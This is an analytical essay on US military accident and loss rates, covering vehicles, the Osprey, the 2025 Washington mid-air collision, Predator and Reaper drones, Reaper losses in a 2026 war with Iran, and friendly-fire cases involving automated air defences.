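Ground vehicles get less attention than aircraft, perhaps because each accident costs less. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 3,753 non-combat accidents involving Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles, such as trucks and armoured carriers, over fiscal years 2010 to 2019. They killed 123 service members. Common causes included inattentive drivers, lapses in supervision and gaps in training. These numbers can't be turned into a rate without the miles driven, so they don't show whether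 an hour in a truck is more dangerous than an hour in a helicopter.

Accidents of all kinds kill more US service members than the enemy does, except at the height of a war. According to a Congressional Research Service tally, accidents caused 31.9 per cent of active-duty deaths from 2006 to 2018, a period that includes the worst fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Deaths in action made up 16.3 per cent, not counting service members who later died of their wounds. The ratio of accidental to combat deaths rose as the wars wound down. In 2017, according to the House Armed Services Committee, 80 service members died in training accidents and 21 in combat.

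Most accidental deaths in the military do not involve military equipment. In fiscal 2025 the Navy and Marine Corps together had 101 accidental deaths, only 14 of them on duty. Another 73 people died in off-duty traffic accidents, 45 of them on motorcycles. The Navy averages about one on-duty accident a year in military and commercial vehicles. Even perfect automation of the fleet's ships, aircraft and trucks would not have prevented most of the 101 deaths.

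### Why the rates move

Many people blame accidents on the pace of operations. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the long Red Sea deployment of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman explained part of the Navy's 2025 increase. He said that a ship that operates more has more opportunities for accidents, and that a long deployment wears out people and equipment, down to the non-slip coating on the deck. Only this wear should raise the rate per flight hour. In *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air*, a report for the Virginia broadcaster WHRO, Walsh (2026) also links many of the Navy's worst accidents in 2026 to ships sent to conflicts.

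The Air Force's record is evidence against this explanation. The service went to war with Iran in February 2026 and still had its lowest accident rate of the decade in late May. Wear may take longer than three months to show, or it may affect carriers more than air bases, but a busy year is clearly not enough on its own to raise the rate.

Too little flying could also be dangerous. John Nance, a former military pilot, told PBS that the accidents might be a delayed effect of the pandemic, when crews flew much less and their skills suffered. The overall rate in Warren's table was lowest in fiscal 2021, in the middle of the pandemic. This is consistent with a delayed effect, because pilots who missed early training may have accidents only years later, when they are leading others. Testing the idea would require data on each pilot's flying hours, not just totals for each service.

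Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth partly blames Congress. He argues that flying hours and maintenance suffer when Congress fails to pass a budget on time and funds the government through continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that mostly hold spending at the previous year's level. That is plausible, but fiscal 2025 does not fit the explanation well. The Pentagon spent the whole year under continuing resolutions and had its fewest aviation accidents since 2021.

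There is more direct evidence of trouble with equipment and maintenance. In 2026 the Army identified 80 suspect transmissions in its Apaches and grounded the affected helicopters, about a tenth of the fleet. A transmission failure can disable the tail rotor, the electrical power and the hydraulics, and an Army safety newsletter linked one Class A accident to such a failure. Four of the Navy's 14 aviation accidents up to 25 August were engine fires in F/A-18 fighters, none of which hurt anyone. The list of accidents doesn't show whether the F/A-18's engines are getting less reliable or just more expensive to repair. In 2020 the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety found that both aircrews and maintenance crews were becoming less experienced.

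Army leaders mainly blamed the 2024 spike on training and experience. Pilots had become less experienced just as Russia's invasion of Ukraine turned the Army's attention to large wars and made training harder. The Army ordered extra safety training, and in 2025 it matched its lowest accident total in ten years. This fits the Army's explanation, but a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one anyway, and the Apache's rate was high again in 2026. According to the Army newsletter, human error was the main cause of just over half of that year's Apache accidents, counting minor ones.

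Inexperience and worn equipment are the best-supported explanations for the rise in accident rates to 2024, mainly because investigators keep finding them in individual accidents. Nobody has shown how much of the rise each one explains. The Pentagon set up a task force in January 2026 to look for common causes. The relative importance of the two causes affects how many accidents could be prevented by replacing pilots with software. Software does not lose proficiency when the flying budget runs out, but it can't land an Apache if a transmission failure has left it with no working controls.

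### The Osprey: known hazards left open

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Four Osprey accidents have killed 20 service members since 2022. The Marine Corps and Air Force had 18 serious (Class A or Class B) Osprey accidents outside combat in fiscal 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025).

The rates for those two years were well above the averages for the previous eight. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony to Congress by a GAO director, gives them per 100,000 flight hours:

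| Service | Average, 2015–2022 | Average, 2023–2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.58 | 13.93 | 62% |
| Air Force | 50.58 | 88.74 | 75% |

The two services could have expected about 11 serious accidents at the earlier rates, but had 18. Chance alone would produce 18 or more about 3 per cent of the time at those rates, so the increase is probably real.

The gap between the services is more striking than the increase. The Air Force's rate was six times the Marines' with basically the same aircraft. Air Force crews use it for long-range special operations, while the Marines mostly carry troops and supplies. The two versions also carry different equipment, which affects repair bills. But a gap this wide is a reason not to judge any machine by another operator's accident rate.

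The Osprey's managers knew about many of its hazards. Since 2010 the office that runs the programme for all three services had identified 79 risks in the aircraft. By June 2025 it had closed 45 and left 34 without a full response. Six of those 34 are hazards of military flying in general, such as bird strikes, which the programme has accepted for the life of the aircraft. The other 28 had been unresolved for a median of about nine years, and 17 of them were between six and 14 years old. Only one other aircraft in the Navy and Marine Corps had more unresolved "catastrophic" risks, meaning ones that could kill someone or destroy the aircraft.

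Officials gave GAO several reasons: the engineering fixes were difficult and expensive, funding priorities kept shifting, and taking aircraft out of use for changes was hard to arrange across three services. Some information the services already had also did not reach crews. Investigators of the November 2023 crash off Japan, which killed eight people, found that the programme office had not passed on its earlier risk assessments of the proprotor gearbox, which connects the engine to the rotor. From 2020 to 2025 the three services held no joint conference to compare lessons on emergency procedures.

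Osprey units named tired, overstretched maintenance crews and inexperienced pilots among their main safety problems, but the programme office left these hazards out of the process because each service manages its own personnel and training. Yet of the 242 causes that investigators cited in serious accidents, 138 were human error in operating the aircraft and 73 involved failed parts. The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations in December 2025, but all were still open in July 2026.

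Crewed aircraft stay in service even when some known hazards have not been eliminated. The services kept flying the Osprey, apart from a grounding of more than three months after the crash off Japan, while engineers worked on some risks and work on others was held up for lack of money. That decision can be defended, because grounding the fleet until every risk was closed would have removed an aircraft that does jobs no other can. It is hard to justify leaving crews uninformed about hazards that somebody had already analysed.

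### The collision over Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Both had trained crews who were in contact with air traffic controllers.

An Army investigation completed in May 2026 attributed the 2025 collision between a helicopter and a jet to several systemic failures (Shepardson, 2026, *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision*). It identified two broken radio transmissions as the key factor, because the helicopter crew missed critical details from the controller. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, had found in 2025 that the crew probably did not hear the word "circling", which would have told them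 that the jet was turning towards a different runway. Seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter was pressing the microphone button, which blocked part of the message.

The missed words might not have been fatal without other problems. PBS reports that the Black Hawk's altimeter was faulty and that there were problems with the pilot's night-vision goggles. More fundamentally, the helicopter route ran beneath the approach to the runway. Even with both aircraft at their proper heights, the vertical gap could be as little as 75 feet, so a small error in altitude could close it.

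The Federal Aviation Administration had received warnings about helicopters around the airport and had not acted on them. The agency's own data also showed the risk. According to the Safety Board, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. These encounters did not count toward any accident rate because they were near misses. The collision added one accident to the Army's Class A total for fiscal 2025, which matched the ten-year low.

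## How often remotely piloted aircraft and drones are lost

Two US Air Force drones have flown long enough to build up an accident record worth comparing with a crewed aircraft's. They are the MQ-1 Predator, a light propeller plane that the Air Force had retired by 2018, and the MQ-9 Reaper, its larger and more expensive successor. A pilot and a sensor operator on the ground fly each one, often from another continent. The Air Force Safety Center's tables, which for the Reaper end with fiscal 2021, cover more than two million flight hours for each:

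| Aircraft | Flight hours | Class A accidents | Aircraft destroyed | Class A accidents per 100,000 hours | Aircraft destroyed per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 2,079,054 | 134 | 117 | 6.45 | 5.63 |
| Reaper | 2,673,310 | 62 | 43 | 2.32 | 1.61 |

The Predator had one serious accident for every 15,500 flight hours, and the Reaper had one for every 43,000. Crewed US military aircraft had one for every 77,000 hours in fiscal 2020 and one for every 50,000 in 2024, so both drones look worse, the Predator much worse.

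Nearly nine in ten of the Predator's Class A accidents destroyed the aircraft, compared with about seven in ten of the Reaper's. Price probably explains part of the difference, because a Predator cost only a few million dollars and repairable damage seldom reached the Class A threshold.

### How the rates fell

The Predator had about 26 Class A accidents in its first 96,000 hours, a rate of about 27 per 100,000 hours. The Reaper had 11 in its first 108,000 hours, a rate of about 10. Although these numbers are small, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. After those early periods, the rates work out at about 5.4 for the Predator and 2.0 for the Reaper, a fall of about four-fifths for each.

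Air Force Times (2018) describes the same pattern in the Predator, the Reaper and the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone. All three had high rates when they entered service, which dropped sharply as operators gained practice and flight hours built up, then levelled out. In the Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft), the analyst Greg Grigson credits better pilot training and airframe changes. Grigson also says the Reaper and Global Hawk have redundant systems similar to those of crewed aircraft, so a single failure is less likely to bring one down.

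The Reaper also benefited from mistakes made with the Predator. The Air Force worked out safe procedures on the Predator and then applied them to later drones, according to the U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*. Comparing the two at the same number of flight hours is therefore a little unfair to the Predator, because the Air Force already knew how to run drones when it began flying the Reaper. An autonomous aircraft could benefit less from this experience, since much of what the Air Force learned concerned crews.

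### Compared with the F-16

Whether a Reaper is safer than a fighter depends on which part of the record you use. Over its lifetime, the Reaper has had 2.32 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with between 3 and 4 for the F-16, a single-engine fighter that entered service in the late 1970s. The F-16's rate is roughly half the Predator's 6.45. Grigson made a similar point with figures for fiscal 2011, when the Reaper's cumulative rate was also below the F-16's.

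But a lifetime rate averages an aircraft's worst years with its best. The F-16 had many of its accidents in its first two decades, so its lifetime rate overstates how dangerous F-16s are now.

In two recent years, Air Force drones had Class A accidents at more than twice the rate of crewed aircraft. In fiscal 2021, drones of all types had 1.96 per 100,000 flight hours and crewed aircraft had 0.94 (Air Force Times, 2022). In fiscal 2023 the rates were 2.91 and 1.18 (Air Force Times, 2024). The drones had 15 of these accidents over the two years, in roughly 615,000 hours, and would have had six or seven at the crewed rates. The margin of error for a count of 15 is about eight, so the difference is slightly too large to put down to chance.

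The gap narrows if accidents are defined differently. Senator Warren's letter gives higher rates for crewed aircraft in the same two years, 1.14 and 1.79, probably because it includes accidents on the ground. At those rates, the drones would have had about nine accidents, which is within the margin. Drones were probably still doing worse than crewed aircraft, but these two years of data don't show by how much.

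The remaining option is to compare aircraft at the same age. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, object to setting an aircraft with about 140,000 flight hours beside one with more than four million, because cumulative rates generally fall as hours accumulate. They compared the Reaper's early Class A record with the early records of several crewed Air Force aircraft, using a chi-square goodness-of-fit test. This test measures how far a set of counts strays from what some benchmark predicts:

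χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

The Predator and Reaper give a simple example. At the Predator's early rate, the Reaper would have had about 29 accidents in its first 108,000 hours. It had 11, so χ² is (11 − 29)² ÷ 29, or about 11. With one comparison of this kind, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. (The calculation treats the Predator's rate as exactly known, although it rests on only 26 accidents. Allowing for that weakens the result without overturning it.)

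However, age is only a rough proxy for maturity. The F-16 flew its first 100,000 hours a quarter of a century before the Reaper did, with older engines and safety practices. A drone that only matched the early F-16's safety record would fall short of what engineers can now do.

An Air Force officer named Montgomery, whose base flew Predators, defended them in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Montgomery said that an average F-16 wing flew about 15,000 hours a year in combat and the Predators about ten times that, so people noticed more crashes. But the Predator's accident rate, then 6.6 per 100,000 hours, already accounts for the extra flying hours. Montgomery also said the rate was falling faster than the F-16's had at a similar stage, which is encouraging, although a rate that starts very high has further to fall.

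The unit of comparison matters as much as the years chosen. Suppose a Reaper flies for 20 hours at a time and an F-16 for two. At their lifetime rates, the Reaper would have nearly five serious accidents per 10,000 flights and the F-16 less than one. A commander who needs a road watched all day should still care about accidents per hour, because it would take ten F-16 flights to cover the same hours as one Reaper flight.

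Almost any drone can look safe if the comparison is generous enough. The Air Force once compared its three main drones, which had 3.23 losses per 100,000 hours, with general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying and had a rate of more than 12. An Air Force safety official, Marshall, said he would rather have the drones flying over his house. But US civil accident figures include any aircraft with substantial damage, however cheap the aircraft. A badly damaged $50,000 private aeroplane is included in the civil count, while a drone with the same repair bill would fall far short of Class A.

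### After 2021

The Air Force's public record for the Reaper ends with fiscal 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap*. Since then the Safety Center has published counts only for uncrewed aircraft as a whole, without saying which types they include.

*A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) gives the yearly numbers of uncrewed Class A accidents: 3 in 2018, 6 a year from 2019 to 2021, 4 in 2022, 9 in 2023, 7 in 2024, and 3 in 2025 by August. From 2018 to 2024 the average was just under six a year, and the counts varied no more than would be expected by chance. The article describes an overall increase since 2018, but that year had the lowest full-year count, so almost any later year would look like an increase.

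The bigger change came earlier. The Safety Center counted 87 Class A accidents involving uncrewed aircraft in about a decade, and roughly half of them happened before 2018. An obvious possible cause is the retirement of the Predator, the Air Force's most accident-prone drone.

The published counts and rates imply that Air Force drones flew a little over 300,000 hours in each of fiscal 2021 and 2023. If they flew about as much in 2022 and 2024, the 20 accidents from 2022 to 2024 give a rate of roughly 2.2 per 100,000 hours. Reapers probably did most of that flying, so their accident rate seems to have stayed near 2, which fits the levelling out that Air Force Times described in 2018.

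### What still brings them down

Air Force accident reports since 2021 cover 12 Reapers lost outside combat, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*. Investigators blamed some of the losses on mechanical failures and others on pilot error.

One Reaper came down in the Mediterranean in December 2024 after the part joining its propeller to its engine failed. The crew spent 16 minutes running through checklists to restore thrust, then shut down the engine and ditched the aircraft. Nobody recovered the wreck, so the investigators could not be certain which component had broken. The manufacturer, General Atomics, suspected a retaining ring that was about halfway to its scheduled replacement at 3,000 flight hours. The part had a "history of excessive wear and failure", so its weakness was known before the crash, as was the case with the Osprey's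 gearbox.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*, a $23.6 million Reaper lost in the Middle East in August 2025 was on its first flight after an engine change. A damaged wire in the fuel system stopped the new engine after a day-long mission. Task & Purpose reports that the pilot, in South Dakota, glided the aircraft for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing that buckled its landing gear. U.S. forces then destroyed the aircraft where it lay, but the loss still counted as an accident because the damaged wire had caused the forced landing.

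Losing the control link is a danger only for drones, because a pilot in the cockpit doesn't need one. A drone that loses contact normally follows a preset route until the signal returns, but this doesn't help if the fault also affects navigation or the fuel runs out first. More autonomy could reduce these losses, though the aircraft would then be making decisions while nobody could correct them.

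The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone weighing about half a tonne, shows how automation can create new ways to crash. Operators control it with a keyboard and mouse, and it takes off and lands automatically, so it needs less manual flying than the Reaper. The army bought 54 and lost at least five, or 9 per cent, between October 2014 and June 2018. British investigators found that in the 2014 crash, the aircraft's computer registered a touchdown while the Watchkeeper was still in the air. The crew had overridden protections that might have stopped the landing. Britain announced in November 2024 that it would retire the Watchkeeper.

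Five crashes are too few for a precise rate, but they show that removing the pilot's controls doesn't eliminate pilot error, because the crew can still choose the wrong setting.

### Reapers over Yemen and Iran

By fiscal 2021, accidents had destroyed 43 Reapers in nearly 2.7 million hours of flying. The United States lost at least 45 in under six months in the war with Iran.

General Atomics built the Reaper for the Pentagon to use in counter-terrorism, in places with little air defence, and it flies at about 300 miles per hour, according to WDEF's *U.S. military has lost 2 more MQ-9 Reaper drones*. But Iran and the Houthis in Yemen have missiles that find aircraft with cameras and heat sensors, which, unlike radar, give little warning. These missiles worked particularly well against Reapers over Yemen in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*.

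General Atomics sells pods that can carry flares and jammers for the Reaper. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who once commanded Reaper crews, told Task & Purpose that nobody had thought them worth the money. Part of the Reaper's loss rate therefore comes from the decision not to buy them.

The count of 45 has a complicated history. The Pentagon had published no full tally by May, so the early figures came from anonymous officials who spoke to CBS News, and other outlets passed them on, among them Xinhua's *U.S. military loses 16 MQ-9 Reaper drones in war with Iran* (2026) and Militarnyi's *US Loses 24 MQ-9 Reapers in War With Iran*. The Washington Post supplied the highest figure, in a report carried as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). The main counts were:

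| Date in 2026 | Reapers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 11 lost | CBS News, two officials |
| 1 April | 16 lost | CBS News, two officials |
| 9 April | 24 lost | CBS News, one unnamed source |
| 13 May | 24 lost | Congressional Research Service, from the April press figure |
| July | About 30 shot down | A US defence official |
| 13 August | At least 45 lost | Washington Post, three officials |
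| 5 October | 45 lost | Congressional Research Service, from the August press figure |

The Congressional Research Service took both of its figures from press reports, so they are not official confirmation. The true total may have changed between the dates when reporters got new numbers. By 13 May the figure of 24 was more than a month old and probably too low. Air Force Times (2026) reported that week that the Air Force had about 135 Reapers left. The Post put the Air Force's fleet at 165 before the war, so it had already shrunk by about 30.

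The Air Force had 182 Reapers in October 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. It had 47 fewer by May, but they can't all be counted as war losses because the fleet was already shrinking, partly through planned retirements.

Defence24's *US MQ-9 Reaper losses* says the United States had lost about 42 Reapers by early May, but that figure probably comes from misreading a May list by the Congressional Research Service. The list included 42 aircraft of all types lost or damaged, and only 24 were Reapers. The article also infers from the later total of 45 that losses then slowed drastically, but with about 30 Reapers lost by mid-May, losses over the following three months would be nearer 15 than three.

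In June, the Washington Times (2026) also gave a total of 45 lost Reapers, but it added 28 lost in the Iran war to 17 that the Houthis had shot down over nine years. The Post's 45 covers the Iran war alone.

Officials and reporters also used "lost" and "shot down" interchangeably. An official told the Post that an unspecified number of the 45 had crashed after their link to the operators failed. Martinez (2026) reported in *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* that some of the earliest losses happened on the ground. The Jerusalem Post gives the July figure of roughly 30 shot down alongside the August total of 45. The two figures are a month apart and Iran kept firing, so the other 15 were not necessarily accidents.

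When a drone crashes because its communications link failed, the crash is a combat loss if Iran jammed the signal and an accident if a satellite terminal broke. If the wreck is in Iran, investigators may be unable to tell which happened. The same list of "combat losses" includes an MQ-4C Triton, a Navy surveillance drone, although the Navy recorded its crash in April as an accident.

Reports tend to become more certain over time about why an aircraft was lost. The United States lost seven Reapers in the fight with the Houthis between 31 March and 22 April 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted a defence official who said that hostile fire was the likely cause but that investigations were still under way. A year later Task & Purpose listed all seven as shot down without any caveat, which may well be right.

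The share of the fleet lost also depends on which services' aircraft are counted. The Post's figure of 25 per cent is based on 45 losses and a fleet of 185 Reapers, 20 of which belong to the Marine Corps. The Marines, who mostly operate in the Asia-Pacific, lost none. The Air Force alone lost 27 per cent of its Reapers.

The losses reflect where commanders sent the Reaper more than how safe it is. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of the Air Force, called the Reaper perhaps the war's "most valuable player", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*.

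### When losing the aircraft is part of the plan

Cantwell argues for accepting the losses because a downed Reaper, unlike a crewed aircraft, has no crew to rescue. After Iran shot down an F-15E in April, President Trump said the rescue had involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. US forces also had to destroy two of their own MC-130J transport planes, worth more than $100 million each, because the planes could not leave.

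A Reaper is still expensive, though estimates of its price vary. The Air Force's last contract, in 2020, priced one at about $16 million. Accident reports give $13 million to $26 million, and the Post $30 million to $50 million, depending on sensors and weapons. At those prices, 45 Reapers cost from about $600 million to more than $2 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for all the equipment lost in the war up to 1 August is similarly uncertain, ranging from $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion depending on what the Pentagon buys as replacements.

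The Pentagon now wants large numbers of cheaper drones for the same work and expects to lose many of them, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). For an expendable system like this, bought cheaply enough that its loss is planned for, aircraft destroyed per 100,000 hours is the wrong measure. A buyer needs to know what each successful mission costs:

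cost per successful mission = (running cost + chance of loss × replacement price) ÷ chance of success

A drone that is lost more often can still cost less per successful mission. In a hypothetical comparison, two drones each cost $50,000 a mission to run. One costs $30 million to buy and is lost once in 300 missions, which adds an average of $100,000 per mission. The other costs $1 million and is lost once in 20 missions, 15 times as often, which adds $50,000. If the expensive drone succeeds on 90 per cent of its missions, each success costs about $167,000. The cheaper drone costs less per success only if it succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, each success costs about $143,000, and at 50 per cent it costs $200,000.

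In late 2022, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, and Ukrainian co-authors estimated that Ukraine had lost about 90 per cent of the drones it used in the first five months of the full-scale war. They based this on data from Ukraine's general staff. A quadcopter survived about three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone about six, and only around a third of missions succeeded.

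If each quadcopter flight lasted half an hour, one loss every three flights would be about 67,000 losses per 100,000 flight hours, some 10,000 times the Predator's accident rate. That rate is useless for deciding whether to fly one. By the formula above, ignoring running costs, if a quadcopter has a one-in-three chance of being lost and a one-in-three chance of succeeding, each successful mission costs as much as one quadcopter, or a couple of thousand dollars. An army would pay that without hesitation to find an enemy gun.

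By spring 2023, RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming. The small attack drones it studied in early 2025 are one-way weapons that a pilot steers into a target through a video link, so even a successful mission destroys the drone. Between 60 and 80 per cent failed to reach their target, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill. An army therefore needed two and a half to five drones for each hit, and most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them. Yet small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

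These are estimates from a wartime army and from researchers who talked to its units, and outsiders can't check them against a full log. Soldiers may overstate hits, and units short of drones have a reason to overstate losses. Conditions at the front have also changed since early 2025. But the broad finding that a weapon can usually fail and still do most of the damage doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

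Cost per mission doesn't account for the danger to people on the ground. The cheap drone in the example above crashes 15 times as often, so each crash would have to be 15 times less likely to hurt someone for the danger to bystanders to stay the same. A smaller airframe helps, but an attack drone that loses its video link a kilometre short of its target still comes down with its explosives. This may not matter much over an empty field by the front line, but over a town the danger to bystanders could outweigh the value of hitting the target.

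An army that uses expendable drones needs to record where they fall and whom they hurt, even if it no longer cares about losing the drones themselves. Accident rules that put a destroyed quadcopter in the lowest class give it little reason to do so. Heavy losses to enemy action also make faults hard to notice. If jamming brings down half of a unit's drones and a navigation bug brings down another tenth, the operators will see much the same thing on their screens in both cases.

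### When nobody is steering

Almost all of these figures are for aircraft that people steer. The propeller couplings on autonomous Reapers would wear out at the same rate, and Iranian missiles would hit the aircraft about as often if they flew the same routes at the same speed. Fewer would be lost to broken links if their navigation systems were good enough, and they would not make a tired pilot's mistakes.

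The Air Force's accident tables give no estimate of how often an autonomous Reaper would make mistakes of its own. A Reaper may circle for 20 hours and fire once or not at all, so its errors in choosing targets would need to be measured per engagement rather than per flight hour. The tables record neither wrong choices nor engagements.

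## Accident investigations in which automation or misidentification played a part

The best evidence on wrong choices of target comes from investigations of single accidents. Investigators can often establish what a screen displayed, who believed it and how long they had to decide. People also pick wrong targets without software, and an automated weapon has to be judged against the human record.

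### Friendly fire when a person decides

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or nearly a quarter. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20 per cent of casualties in wars generally. These shares depend heavily on how many troops the enemy kills. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been only 3 per cent of the total, even though US troops would have been no more careful.

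Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The two aviators in that jet saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

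The trouble had begun hours earlier, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis retaliated for US air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. When the last jets came back, sailors on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

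The cruiser's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system should have revealed the error. IFF sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply identifies a friend, but no reply can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a fault in the equipment that sends the signal. The Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having problems with its own radar.

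Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 and started 15 training initiatives. It also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that tracks and engages targets for many of its warships, after finding that the IFF problem extended beyond cruisers. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only poor training, backup and cohesion. Anyone who read only the summary would attribute the shootdown entirely to human failure and would not learn that the decision to fire was based on bad data.

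Much less is known about the three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and all six crew members ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later cited unnamed sources who implicated at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays another anonymous account, in which a single F/A-18 launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The official statement and the press reports don't necessarily conflict, because a country's air defences can include its fighters.

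Three days after the F-15E shootdown, New Lines Magazine presented it as a warning about AI and wrote that the consensus pointed to a Patriot missile battery. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, the case is mainly one of human error. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service now lists the jets as friendly-fire losses, but that classification doesn't establish why they were fired on.

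A US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. In a preliminary finding, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system. Its computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can automate much of an attack. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a radar locked on to a third.

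The best-documented case is the loss of a British Tornado bomber, which an RAF Board of Inquiry investigated. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings. On the night of 22–23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

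The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

The crew also followed their Army training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not concentrate on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to an Army briefing from the same year, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky.

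The Tornado's crew did not know that its IFF had a fault. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The Board concluded that the most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power could not have answered in that mode either.

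The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace picture, and the Board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working alone, not that the machine was making the decisions.

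This crew had a symbol, an unanswered question and almost no other evidence, so their case doesn't fit automation bias very well, which is the habit of following a machine when other available evidence shows it is wrong. They might have waited if they had been more sceptical, but a data link would have given them a reason to wait.

Most of the British recommendations concerned things Britain controlled. The RAF's Strike Command asked for a two-way IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. It also wanted air and ground commanders to coordinate their use of airspace more closely, because the Tornado's route home had been planned without regard to the Patriots' positions.

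Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). This time the cause may have been a false ballistic-missile track, known as a ghost track. Pulses from several Patriot radars close together could create these tracks when the radars followed the same aircraft.

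Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts these three incidents among the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, a friendly-fire rate of 25 per cent, but no Patriot fired at the F-16. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the 11 aircraft and missiles they hit, or 18 per cent, were friendly. Both rates are very high, though they are based on few cases. The risk per flight through airspace covered by Patriots, which may matter more to a pilot, was much lower because most flights passed without incident.

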